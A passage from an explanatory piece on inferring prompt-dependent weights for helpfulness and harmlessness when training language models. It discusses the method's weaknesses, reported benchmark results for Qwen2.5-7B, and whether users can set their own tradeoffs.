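where a smaller τ makes the weights more unequal. If the preferred answer scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, τ = 1 gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

The idea is that raters prefer answers with the right balance of objectives for the prompt. But a high score on an objective doesn't mean the objective mattered to the raters. Every sensible answer about the boiling point of water is harmless, so harmlessness cannot explain why raters preferred one of them, yet the formula may give it a large weight. The weights also depend on each score's zero point, which comparisons do not determine. Adding one point to every harmlessness score would change the weights in the example to 0.5 and 0.5. Developers therefore need to put the scores on a common scale before computing the weights.

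The inferred weights still beat equal ones in tests. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each and had GPT-4o compare the answers with those of a fixed reference model. The version with inferred weights won 47.3% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, compared with 41.4% for equal weights. On the harder Arena-Hard, it won 63.5%, compared with 44.2%. This suggests that the answers were better in general, not that they matched any particular user's priorities. A theorem in the paper also supports varying the weights with the prompt, but it assumes that each prompt has one correct set of weights, which is false if the best answers are incommensurable.

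Whether users can choose their own tradeoff depends on how the developer uses the network that infers the weights. If the inferred weights affect only training, users have no control over them. The developer can instead use them as defaults in a weight-conditioned model, which lets users supply their own weights. Users who keep the defaults will still get the tradeoff inferred by the network.

In both versions, the network takes only the prompt as input, so two people who ask in the same words for a reply to the same friend get the same weights, even if one cares much more about candour. A chatbot could show the user an answer produced with the inferred weights next to one produced with different weights, and ask which is closer to what they want.
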